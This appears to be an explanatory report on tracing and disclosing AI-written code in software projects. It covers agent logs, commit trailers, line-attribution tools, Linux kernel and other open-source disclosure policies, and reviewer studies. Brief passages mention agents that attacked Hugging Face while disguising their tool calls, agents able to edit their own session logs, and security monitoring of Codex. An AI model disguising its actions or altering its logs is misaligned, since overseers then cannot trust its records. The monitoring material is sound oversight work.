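The approval field has to record how each action was approved. If it contains only "approved", a reader can't tell whether the developer read the prompt, an allow rule saved months earlier matched, or a checker decided. The result field shows whether the agent completed the action or only attempted it.

OpenAI (2026) describes its own use of Codex, which can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and each connection the network proxy allowed or blocked to a company's monitoring systems. OpenAI uses these records alongside ordinary security logs, which show that a process started or a file changed but rarely why. When security software flags something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads the original request and the events around it, then passes its analysis to the security team. The team has to decide whether the activity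 was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake, or a real problem. OpenAI does not report how often the triage agent's analysis is correct.

The security logs also record activity that the harness's log misses. For `npm test`, the harness records the command and its output, but not every file that the test script opened. Even a complete log can be misleading, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 disguised their tool calls.

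A log on the developer's own machine, such as Claude Code's session file, is weak evidence if the developer or the agent can edit it. Madatha's control system makes tampering easier to detect by chaining the entries together. Each entry includes a hash (a short code computed from the content) of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can still compute a new chain, so the team should send the entries to a server that neither the developer nor the agent controls. Madatha's record also links a requirement to the changed file and its test only if the agent reports those links.

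### Secrets in transcripts

A transcript, the full record of a session, can contain anything the agent read. If the agent printed the login project's `.env` file, the passwords are in the transcript, and sending the transcript to a central log would let more people see them. Prompts can also contain customer data or confidential plans. Codex has a separate setting for whether its exported logs include the text of prompts.

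The repository is a particularly bad place for transcripts because everyone who copies it gets them, and they are hard to remove from its history. Git AI, an open-source tool that tracks AI-written code, has stored them elsewhere since version 1.0, partly to keep personal data and secrets out of repositories. In the version for teams, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript, according to Git AI's *Changelog*. This protects developers, but a reviewer who doubts a developer's account of a change needs that developer's help to check it. A team could reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the short log fields for years and deleting transcripts after a few weeks, but it would lose the detail that explains why the agent acted.

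Few public projects have usable transcripts. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SWE-chat, a dataset that links sessions to commits in 205 repositories. Half of the repositories have eight sessions or fewer, and 17.6% have only one.

### Accounts, signatures and trailers

The simplest provenance record is the name on a commit. GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules can commit under their own accounts, while Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name and adds a Co-Authored-By trailer. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used these marks to search 1,226 established GitHub projects and found about 170,000 commits by the five agents between June 2025 and August 2026. About 83% came from Claude Code, which they could recognise only by its trailer, a line of text that a developer can delete.

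Tool settings determine whether a trailer appears. Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A change in the number of trailers may therefore reflect a new default rather than a change in agent use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the command-line version of Codex leaves no trackable mark by default. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found traces of 29 AI coding tools on GitHub, but its method could count only commits where the tool had left a mark.

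A trailer is also easy to forge, since anyone can type one. A signed commit is stronger evidence because the signature shows that somebody with a particular private key signed that exact commit and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who wrote the code. If the agent can sign with the developer's key, its commits look the same as the developer's, so the agent needs its own key as well as its own account.

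### Formats that mark individual lines

A commit often mixes lines from a model with lines from a person. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open format for recording which lines came from each. Each record lists files and line ranges and can identify the commit. It can also label the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, link to the conversation and include a hash of the lines.

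Agent Trace is a format rather than a program, and its specification doesn't define where to store the records or what to do when git rewrites a commit. In late November 2026, it was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated it "Assess" in *Agent Trace* (2026) and reported early interest from teams. Cursor also has a dashboard that estimates what share of committed lines AI wrote, but according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, this is a separate feature limited to Cursor's own product.

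Git AI is a working program, which Git AI's documentation describes in three steps:

1. After an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, a hook saves a checkpoint that marks the new lines as AI-written. Git AI marks the developer's own edits between agent runs as human.
2. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a git note, a piece of text attached to a commit without changing it. The note lists line ranges by session, along with the agent, the model and the human author.
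3. If a later git operation replaces the commit, Git AI writes a matching note for the new one.

Git AI depends on its hooks to capture every edit, because it does not identify AI code by its style. OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026, according to a headline relayed in Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), and the project is now part of OpenAI. The project's documentation still describes it as an open standard for agents from many companies.

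Two other designs add signatures. agentdiff records the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges for each commit, and signs the record. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, an individual's draft posted with the internet standards body IETF, proposes separate trailers for the responsible party, any automated bot and any AI tool. Its optional signature covers the project's files instead of the commit, so it stays valid if git replaces the commit with one that contains identical files. Moving a change on top of colleagues' newer work usually alters the files, which makes the signature invalid.

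### One line from the agent to the main branch

Suppose the agent fixes the login bug by adding this as line 42 of `login.js`:

```js
if (token.expires < now) return null;
```

When an agent writes a line of code, Git AI's hook should mark it as AI-written, but the hook has to recognise the tool that made the edit. Copilot's command-line program and the Codex desktop app changed the names of their tools, and Cursor added a new one. According to Git AI's changelog, each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until an update fixed it.

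Suppose a developer changes `<` to `<=` in a line the model wrote, so that a token expiring at the exact moment of the check also fails. Git AI marks lines that a person edits as human, so this one extra character can remove the model from the line's record. Agent Trace has a "mixed" label for this case, but it does not show that the model wrote nearly all of the line.

When a reviewer merges the pull request, GitHub may squash its three commits into a single new one, depending on the team's settings. The Co-Authored-By trailer disappears unless the new commit's message repeats it. A git note stays with the old commit, and Git's manual lists a separate command for copying it to another. Git AI copies the attribution automatically, but several teams found that notes had been lost or attached wrongly after squash merges, rebases or copying a repository. Git AI has since fixed those cases and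 now tests random sequences of such operations.

Agent Trace has no fixed solution for squashing. To look up a line, a program runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line, then searches for that commit's trace. After a squash, `git blame` returns the new commit, which has no trace unless some tool has created one. The same happens if a colleague later reformats the file.

If a colleague later pastes a line the agent wrote into `admin.js`, `git blame` names the colleague's commit. In 2025, Git AI listed copying and pasting, code formatters and undo among the actions that lost attribution. The project's stated aim in its version 1.0 announcement is to preserve attribution through every git operation, reformatting or refactoring for as long as the code survives. It later removed copy detection from one of its comparisons because the detection wrongly left some lines with no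 data. Agent Trace's hashes can help find code that has moved, but each hash covers a whole range of lines. If the agent wrote lines 40 to 55, the hash of that range will not match line 42 on its own.

A search after this could list the line as human-written in both files, although a model wrote all but one character of it.

### Build attestations and bills of materials

When the team releases the login fix, it can publish two further records. A build attestation is a signed statement of how a system built a package, including the commit it started from. A software bill of materials lists the package's components, such as libraries. Neither normally records who or what wrote each line, but the attestation lets somebody trace a released package back to its commit, and from there to any surviving trailer, note or session log.

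The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can list AI models. This is mainly useful for a model that is part of the product, such as one that answers customers' questions, because a model that only helped write the code is not a component of the product.

Madatha's system applies the idea to the agent's configuration instead. It produces a bill of materials for the instruction files and agent definitions a project uses, and identifies each version by its hash. Of the 6,145 such files Madatha collected, 10.1% were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories, and about three-quarters of the matching pairs were between different organisations. If a shared instruction file turned out to contain an attack, a company with these lists could find every project that had installed it, but would still need the activity logs to find out what the agents did as a result.

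### When there is no record

A complete and protected log is good evidence that a particular tool made a particular change, but it cannot show that nobody used another tool. If a developer asks a chatbot in a browser for the login fix and types in the answer, every record described above would attribute the line to the developer.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as likely AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but its commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The available evidence is not enough to tell who was right.

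The marks miss some AI use. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 200 pull requests that a large dataset treated as human work. In 5.5% of them (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%), the pull request itself showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description. The real share is probably higher, because this check could not find AI use that left no trace in the pull request.

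Software cannot reliably tell from the code whether an agent made a commit that lacks an agent's signature. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test, or 59 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 commits, the best detector would flag about 88, of which 29 would be by agents and 59 by people. Some of the flagged commits attributed to people may contain undisclosed AI code, since the researchers could label commits only by their signatures.

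The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. Given one commit by Claude Code and one by a person, the best detector ranked Claude Code's as more agent-like about 86% of the time. This fell to 60%, not far above chance, when the two commits came from the same project and month and were of similar size. A developer could therefore make the detectors much less accurate by asking Claude Code for shorter messages.

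*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score of 97.2%, but on an easier task. Its classifier had to identify which of five known agents had opened a pull request, not whether an agent had been involved at all.

The line-level formats should do better than detectors because they record edits as they happen. But Git AI's design description and changelog give no error rate, though the changelog lists repaired faults that show some records were wrong.

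Horikawa and colleagues advise projects that need to know about agent use to require disclosure, for example through a commit trailer that the build pipeline checks for. The pipeline can confirm that the trailer is present, but not that it is accurate. The researchers also want agent developers to record attribution at commit time, in signed data that survives squashing.

None of these records can show that a person understood the code. A reviewer could check by asking the developer, for example, why line 42 uses `<=` instead of `<`.

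## Rules for telling reviewers about AI use

To find out how much of a change an agent wrote, and whether anyone understood it, a reviewer usually has to rely on what the contributor reports. Many open-source projects have therefore written disclosure rules. A complete rule settles five things:

- Trigger: which uses of AI the contributor has to mention.
- Place: whether the statement goes in the pull request, where reviewers will see it, or in the commit message, where it becomes part of the project's history.
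- Content: whether the contributor has to name the tool, explain how they used it, or only state that they used one.
- Responsibility: who answers for the work if it is faulty or copied.
- Breach: what happens to people who hide their use of AI or submit poor work.

Deciding which AI use requires disclosure is hard because so many programming tools now include some AI. When Linux developers discussed a disclosure rule in 2025, they had not agreed on which uses it should cover, including whether code completion should count, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. Steven Rostedt suggested requiring disclosure if AI "creates any algorithm for you".

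Other projects use words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which Hora and Robbes (2026) criticise as vague in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. The Godot game engine project starts by presuming that any change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial, but also considers the complexity of the code and the area it affects. Length is a poor guide to risk. The login fix is one line long, but with its comparison reversed it would accept expired tokens and reject valid ones.

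### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel project adopted a detailed disclosure rule in February 2026 and had abandoned much of it by November. Developers email their changes as patches, and a maintainer responsible for the affected part of the kernel decides whether to accept them.

Contributors must add a Signed-off-by trailer to every patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). They can certify that they wrote the code and may submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from somebody else who made the same certification.

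Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, first tried to use the Co-developed-by trailer, which is meant for human co-authors, to credit a model. David Hildenbrand suggested a new trailer, such as Assisted-by. Levin drafted a policy after the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the policy file's history log.

The policy, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, barred agents from adding Signed-off-by on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person submitting the patch has to review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. In its original form, the policy also asked for a trailer that named the agent, the model and any specialised analysis tools. A patch made with AI help might have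 ended like this:

```text
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: A. Developer <dev@example.org>
```

Coccinelle and Sparse are programs that analyse code. Contributors did not have to list everyday tools such as editors and compilers.

The sign-off establishes who is responsible for any problems with the code, but it can't guarantee that there are none. A model can reproduce code from its training data almost word for word, and a contributor who has read every line may still not recognise that someone else wrote it.

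The policy also contains instructions for agents that look for bugs. An agent should try to reproduce the bug, test its fix, and state what it could not build or test. It must let a person do the sending. Like an instruction file, these instructions don't enforce anything, so the maintainer still depends on the person who signs.

### The dispute over the trailer

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, proposed on the developers' mailing list that the trailer should no longer name the model. He complained that the git history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and doubted that anyone would use the information. He would have preferred to abolish disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule anyway. As a compromise, he suggested a shorter form:

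```text
Assisted-by: LLM
```

Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording which model was used. If a court ruling on copyright went against a model, maintainers could find the commits that model might have tainted. They could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove valuable.

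Both uses require the model's name, so the shorter form supports neither. They also require most contributors to add the trailer, but Corbet found one in only 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. A search for tainted code would probably have missed most of it. Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

The next day, Layton (2026) proposed removing the requirement completely, partly because its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, objected that the trailer was already useful for many patches he handled. He wanted a signal for how to review the patch and did not care which model the contributor had used.

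If the information is mainly for reviewers, it doesn't have to stay in the git history. Pinchart (2026) wanted contributors to put it in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) or in a part of the patch email that git discards. Brauner called the trailer "noise in the changelog". But another participant in the same discussion argued that a standard tag is easier to see and search for than a vague paragraph.

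Several developers thought the trailer recorded the wrong thing because they cared more about how a contributor had used AI than about which model. One offered to support a version with a short comment, such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught an agent to add a similar note listing the uses, `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Chehab (2026) quotes Theodore Ts'o, who objected to model names because some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public.

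The policy also didn't specify which uses of AI required a trailer. One developer asked how much help required one, and contrasted a patch that a model had produced in one attempt with one that the contributor had then carefully reviewed. Jori Koolstra asked whether the rule covered AI tools that only review code. The kernel has such a tool, Sashiko.

Vlastimil Babka (2026) argued that nobody could enforce the rule. A contributor who leaves out the trailer can deny having used AI, and the maintainer has no proof. The rule then penalises honest contributors, which gives them a reason to stop disclosing. Babka wanted maintainers to be free to give low priority to anything they perceived as careless AI output, labelled or not.

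On 22 July, Corbet circulated Brauner's shorter form for approval. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before accepting patches, which undermined the policy regardless of the trailers' format. By August, a development version of the kernel's documentation contained `Assisted-by: LLM`.

### Why the kernel dropped it

On 8 October, about 30 invited developers met in Prague for the 2026 Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the shortened trailer altogether. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) summarises LWN's report of the meeting. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 cycle had the trailer, although the developers believed that far more had involved AI. Torvalds worried that a compulsory trailer might scare people away from AI tools, but Shuah Khan still found the trailer useful.

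The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and now supported removal. In mid-October, the patch was still unmerged. By early November, the policy published in the Linux kernel documentation had no section on attribution, so neither the original format nor the shorter one remained. The policy still banned sign-offs by agents and held the contributor fully responsible.

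Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds gave this kind of explanation when he submitted ten patches made with Claude Code that month. He said that Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he had run the benchmarks himself. This gives a reviewer much more information than `Assisted-by: LLM`, but only if contributors volunteer it.

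Pinchart argued that the project should set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use. Of the five parts of a rule, he relies almost entirely on responsibility. This approach avoids arguments about what counts as AI use, but reviewers have to find out for themselves whether contributors understand what they submitted.

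LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects to the decision partly because, if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code is to blame. That loss is real but smaller than it seems, because so few changes were tagged that a missing trailer was already weak evidence that no AI was used.

The blog's other objection concerns the GPL, the kernel's licence, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. In the United States, nobody can claim copyright in purely AI-generated material. LPAR concludes that if people's work is indistinguishable from a model's, nobody will be able to enforce the licence. This goes further than the official guidance the post quotes, which lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a work that also contains AI-generated material. The trailer applied to a whole commit, so it would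 not have identified those contributions anyway.

### Kubernetes and Immich

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't let them list AI as a co-author of a commit or credit it in "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailers, according to an LWN report that Pinchart quoted in the July dispute.

Disclosing AI use in the pull request gives reviewers the information when they need it, and only people are credited in the git history. The disclosure also survives a squash merge, which can remove a commit trailer. However, someone who later tries to trace a flaw with only a copy of the repository has to find the original pull request on GitHub to learn whether AI was involved.

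Immich is a program for storing photos and videos on a private server. Its maintainers ask people not to open pull requests generated by a language model, because they find that such code "tends to need a large amount of back-and-forth", which they consider a very inefficient use of their time. This reason applies better to code that its contributor can't explain or repair than to a small, tested fix from someone who understands it, but with a general ban the maintainers don't have to tell the two apart.

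Projects have other reasons for restricting AI. Mastodon, a social network, discourages AI-assisted contributions without banning them, because it wants to reinforce "genuine human interaction" in its work. Immich's ban is simpler than a disclosure rule because it doesn't need to specify what a statement should contain or where it should go, but it is no easier to enforce. Babka's objection applies more strongly to a ban, because an honest contributor loses the chance to take part, while someone who says nothing may get the code accepted.

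### What 281 policies require

The survey by Hora and colleagues shows that the policies of popular projects rarely ban AI contributions but often set conditions on them. Posch (2026) gives a different picture in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describing Linux as an exception among open-source projects and saying that most of them have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions.

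From the GitHub repositories with at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026, the researchers selected the 2,000 with the most stars, a measure of popularity. They searched contribution guides, dedicated policy files and agents' instruction files for rules on AI, then read the matches to remove irrelevant ones. They found policies in 245 repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux and the Apache Software Foundation. Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies. To check consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 labels (90%).

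| Subject | Position | Share of policies |
|---|---|---:|
| AI in code contributions | Permit or encourage | 83.3% |
| | Forbid | 14.9% |
| Disclosure | Require | 48.8% |
| | State that it is not required | 4.6% |
| | Give no guidance | 46.6% |
| Human involvement | Require a high level | 67.3% |
| Responsibility | Assign it to the contributor | 43.4% |
| AI in discussions with maintainers | Forbid | 27.8% |
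| | Permit | 13.9% |

A high level of involvement means contributors must do things like review, test and explain the code. More policies require this than require disclosure. So a project can care more about whether contributors understand a change than about how they produced it, which is also Torvalds's position. Very few policies take the opposite view, but one project tells contributors they don't have to understand every line an agent generates.

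More than half of the policies (56.6%) do not mention responsibility, but none releases contributors from it. Some of these projects may cover responsibility elsewhere, such as by requiring a DCO sign-off. The stricter attitude to AI in discussions makes sense if maintainers use conversation to check that contributors understand their code. If a developer pastes a model's answer to "Why does line 42 use `<=`?", the reviewer learns nothing about what the developer knows.

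Many policies that require disclosure do not specify where to put it. The researchers found 105 mentions of a place, of which 68 (64.7%) were pull request descriptions and 28 (26.7%) were commit messages. They also counted 122 requirements about content:

- A description of how the contributor used AI: 56
- The name of the agent: 40
- The extent of AI use: 16
- The model version: 9
- The AI-generated code itself: 1

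A policy can be counted more than once, so these counts are not shares of projects. They still show that the kernel's original format was unusual in asking for a model version. The most common requirement is a description of how AI was used, which several kernel developers wanted instead of the version.

These results apply to popular projects with written policies. The search found a policy in only about 12% of the 2,000 repositories, and the others may have no policy or may keep one where the researchers did not look. Half of the repositories with policies had more than 27,200 stars. Such projects attract many contributions from strangers, so they probably need formal rules more than a small project whose members know each other. The survey doesn't cover private company code, where a manager can set the rules and knows who wrote each change.

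Hora and Robbes found in an earlier survey that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI contributions. The rise to 83.3% in the later survey does not prove that projects have become more permissive, because that survey covered more repositories, searched more kinds of file and used different categories. The evidence is stronger that the rules are new and still changing. Hora and colleagues found 92 files devoted to AI policy among the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026, and had already revised about half of the 92.

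### One fix under three policies

Suppose Claude Code wrote the one-line login fix, and the developer changed `<` to `<=`, ran the tests and submitted the result. If the same fix belonged in three different projects, the developer could disclose it like this:

| Project | In the commit message | For the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Kafka | `Generated-by: Claude Code` | Nothing more under this rule |
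| RustPython | `Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-sonnet-4-6`, plus the extent of AI use | "Claude Code wrote this line. I changed the comparison and ran the tests." |
| Kubernetes | No AI trailer | "I used an AI tool to help write this fix." |

Kafka accepts several commit trailers, including the Co-Authored-By trailer that Claude Code can add automatically. RustPython and Kubernetes forbid that trailer. Requests, a widely used Python library, also tells contributors to remove any trailer that credits a model as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. A developer who contributes to all four has to check each project's rule and can't rely on the agent's default setting.

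Some projects ask contributors how much of the work AI did. Kornia, a computer vision library, has three categories: human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. The login fix would count as AI-generated because an agent produced most of the code, but a developer who had spent an hour finding the cause might reasonably choose "AI-assisted". Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the boundary is unclear and promise not to penalise anyone for choosing the wrong category, which removes one reason to understate AI use.

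In other projects, the developer might not need to disclose anything. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a short note only if AI generated a "significant portion" of the submission. The agent wrote nearly all of this change, so a note would be safer, but the wording lets the developer decide whether a single line is significant.

### Penalties for hidden AI use and poor work

Hora and colleagues found that the policies contained 188 measures against what maintainers call AI slop, meaning poor-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning or blocking users (39) and prohibiting autonomous agents (26).

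A maintainer can close a bad pull request without proving that AI wrote it. The database project rqlite, for example, may close without comment anything that shows no apparent thought by the programmer. This avoids the problem of proof that Babka described, but the maintainer still has to read enough of the submission to judge it. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) reports that kernel maintainers may similarly ask for extra testing of patches made by tools, give them lower priority, or reject them without a detailed review.

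Penalties for hiding AI use are harder to apply fairly. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, do not penalise contributors for using AI, but they reject pull requests that they suspect contain undisclosed AI work. Acting on suspicion can stop people who falsely deny using AI, but it can also penalise someone who wrote the code unaided. Neither side may be able to prove its case, as in the dispute over the media player.

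Some penalties apply beyond a single pull request. Projects such as OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, may ban people who submit poor AI-generated work. Ghostty, a terminal program, adds them to a public list that blocks their future contributions, and invites other projects to use it. Someone wrongly accused there could be blocked from other projects whose maintainers never examined the evidence.

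Other measures limit the number of submissions before anyone judges their quality. Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once, and Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires its team's approval before anyone submits a significant change. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. These limits save reviewers' time whether or not contributors disclose AI use, but they also restrict newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Hora and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether such measures reduce poor submissions without driving away good contributors.

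Rules against autonomous agents raise a further difficulty, because an agent may submit work without its user having read the policy. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label a fully automated submission "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, address the agent instead, telling it to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. An agent may ignore that instruction, but Vitest's deadline works even if the agent never reads the policy.

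## Whether disclosure happens and what it changes

Nearly half of the project policies that Hora and colleagues studied require contributors to disclose AI use. To measure how many comply, researchers need a separate estimate of how many used AI.

### How much AI use contributors disclose

In the Linux kernel, AI use appears to be much more common than disclosure. About 10% of recent changes had the AI trailer, but Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the Maintainers Summit that roughly 90% of contributors use language models, according to Linux Stans. Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, while others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash.

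The difference between 10% and Airlie's 90%, which was a guess, overstates how many people broke the rule. A contributor who uses a model for one patch in ten counts towards the 90% but only has to tag that one patch.

A much wider count appears in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. A program checked each commit for four signs of AI use:

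- an agent's account as the author or committer
- an AI tool named as co-author
- an Assisted-by trailer that names an AI tool or model
- another attribution format specific to one tool

The share of commits with at least one sign of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. An earlier study, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), found explicit mentions of AI use in only 156 of more than 250,000 repositories, though it used a different sample and search method.

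The rise does not necessarily mean that developers became more willing to disclose. Claude Code can add a co-author trailer to commits automatically, so many of the developers whose commits carried one may never have decided whether to disclose. Most of the rise came in February and March 2026. Claude Code's trailers appeared on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March, while Copilot's went from 1 to 2. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) found a similar difference between tools. Among commits found by searching for AI-related words, 80.5% of those linked to Claude explicitly credited it, compared with 9.0% for Copilot.

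The result also depends heavily on which projects are studied. RedMonk, an analyst firm, looked for two of the four signs in 15 large projects and found them in under 1% of about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026. In the wider study, a search for all four signs in the same projects gave a rate of only 1.05%, compared with 4.13% in the study's own sample over the same months. Even in that sample, most active repositories had no commits with disclosed AI use over the whole year, and ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of all such commits.

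Both counts miss disclosures in pull request descriptions, where project policies most often ask for them. They also miss agents that leave no mark, which *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) calls "silent".

Instruction files for coding agents allow a rough check on how much AI use goes undisclosed. In the wider sample, 353 repositories had such a file, and 125 of these (35%) had no commit disclosing AI use all year. Somebody had prepared those projects for an agent, so at least some contributors probably used one. But an instruction file doesn't prove that anyone did, and some contributors may have disclosed their AI use in a pull request instead.

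Students show a similar pattern. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) followed three cohorts of a prototyping course and found that AI use grew faster than attribution, which remained a minority practice.

### Whether asking for disclosure helps

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compares eight mainstream scientific Python projects with 11 quantum computing projects. All eight mainstream projects and three of the quantum projects ask about AI use in their pull request templates. In the median mainstream project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% in the median quantum project.

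Asking for disclosure may explain part of this tenfold difference, but contributors to the mainstream projects may also use AI more. In the median mainstream project, more than 95% of pull requests contained no disclosure even though the template asked for one. Some of those contributors will have had nothing to disclose. One person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

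Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) studied what happens when a project adopts an explicit AI policy. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), they found that adoption was associated with more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review.

The association has several possible explanations. Contributors who already used AI may have started to mention it, or a policy that permits AI may have encouraged more people to use it. A project may also have written its policy because AI contributions were already increasing. A count of disclosures cannot separate these explanations, because it leaves out people who used AI without disclosing it.

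It is also unclear why the discussions are longer. Reviewers may ask more questions when they know AI was involved, or AI-generated code may need more discussion. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Experiments with an AI label

Researchers can isolate the effect of disclosure by showing people the same code with different information about its origin. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes three such experiments, which had different results.

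Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

A result like this can't rule out a small effect of the AI label, but it is good evidence that the label doesn't make reviewers much more likely to catch a mistake, at least when they judge a single revision and cannot question its author.

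Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements and editor activity of 28 students as they checked and repaired code written by a language model. Disclosing the code's origin changed how the students worked and improved some measures of their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, reports that participants also searched and verified more but had a higher cognitive workload, and notes that the experiment used short code fragments in a laboratory.

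The third experiment predates today's coding agents. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled ones slightly less often, but the supposed machine author was an automated repair tool, which people may judge differently from a language model.

Tang's and Singh's results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. A person can inspect labelled code more closely and still make the same decision. In the login fix, an AI label might prompt the reviewer to consider what happens when a token expires at the exact moment it is checked. That helps if the reviewer would otherwise have skipped the case and can work out the right answer. If the surrounding code is too complicated for the reviewer to follow, knowing who wrote it doesn't help much.

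Singh's finding on complexity suggests that a team might catch more errors by asking contributors to keep changes simple than by asking them to label AI code. The researchers did not test this directly, because they varied the complexity of the code but did not ask anyone to simplify a real change.

### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers report much larger differences than the experiments found. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and mainly by AI.

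| Reported position | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---:|---:|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve and document a remaining doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

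Judging by each person's two answers, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than other pull requests, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-authored work. Experienced and newer reviewers reported a similar loss of trust.

Respondents reported using about three kinds of checks on average for both AI-written and human-written pull requests, but they chose different ones. For human-written code, 52.6% sometimes trusted the author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust AI output because the tests passed. When AI had written the code, more of them ran or inspected the tests themselves (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written code), and more rewrote part of the logic to check it (20.5%, compared with 11.1%).

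When deciding how far to trust AI-authored code, 57.5% of reviewers considered the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. A disclosure that names only the model therefore leaves out something many reviewers want to know. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of reviewers when the code was AI-authored, compared with 14.6% for other code.

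### Why the survey and the experiments differ

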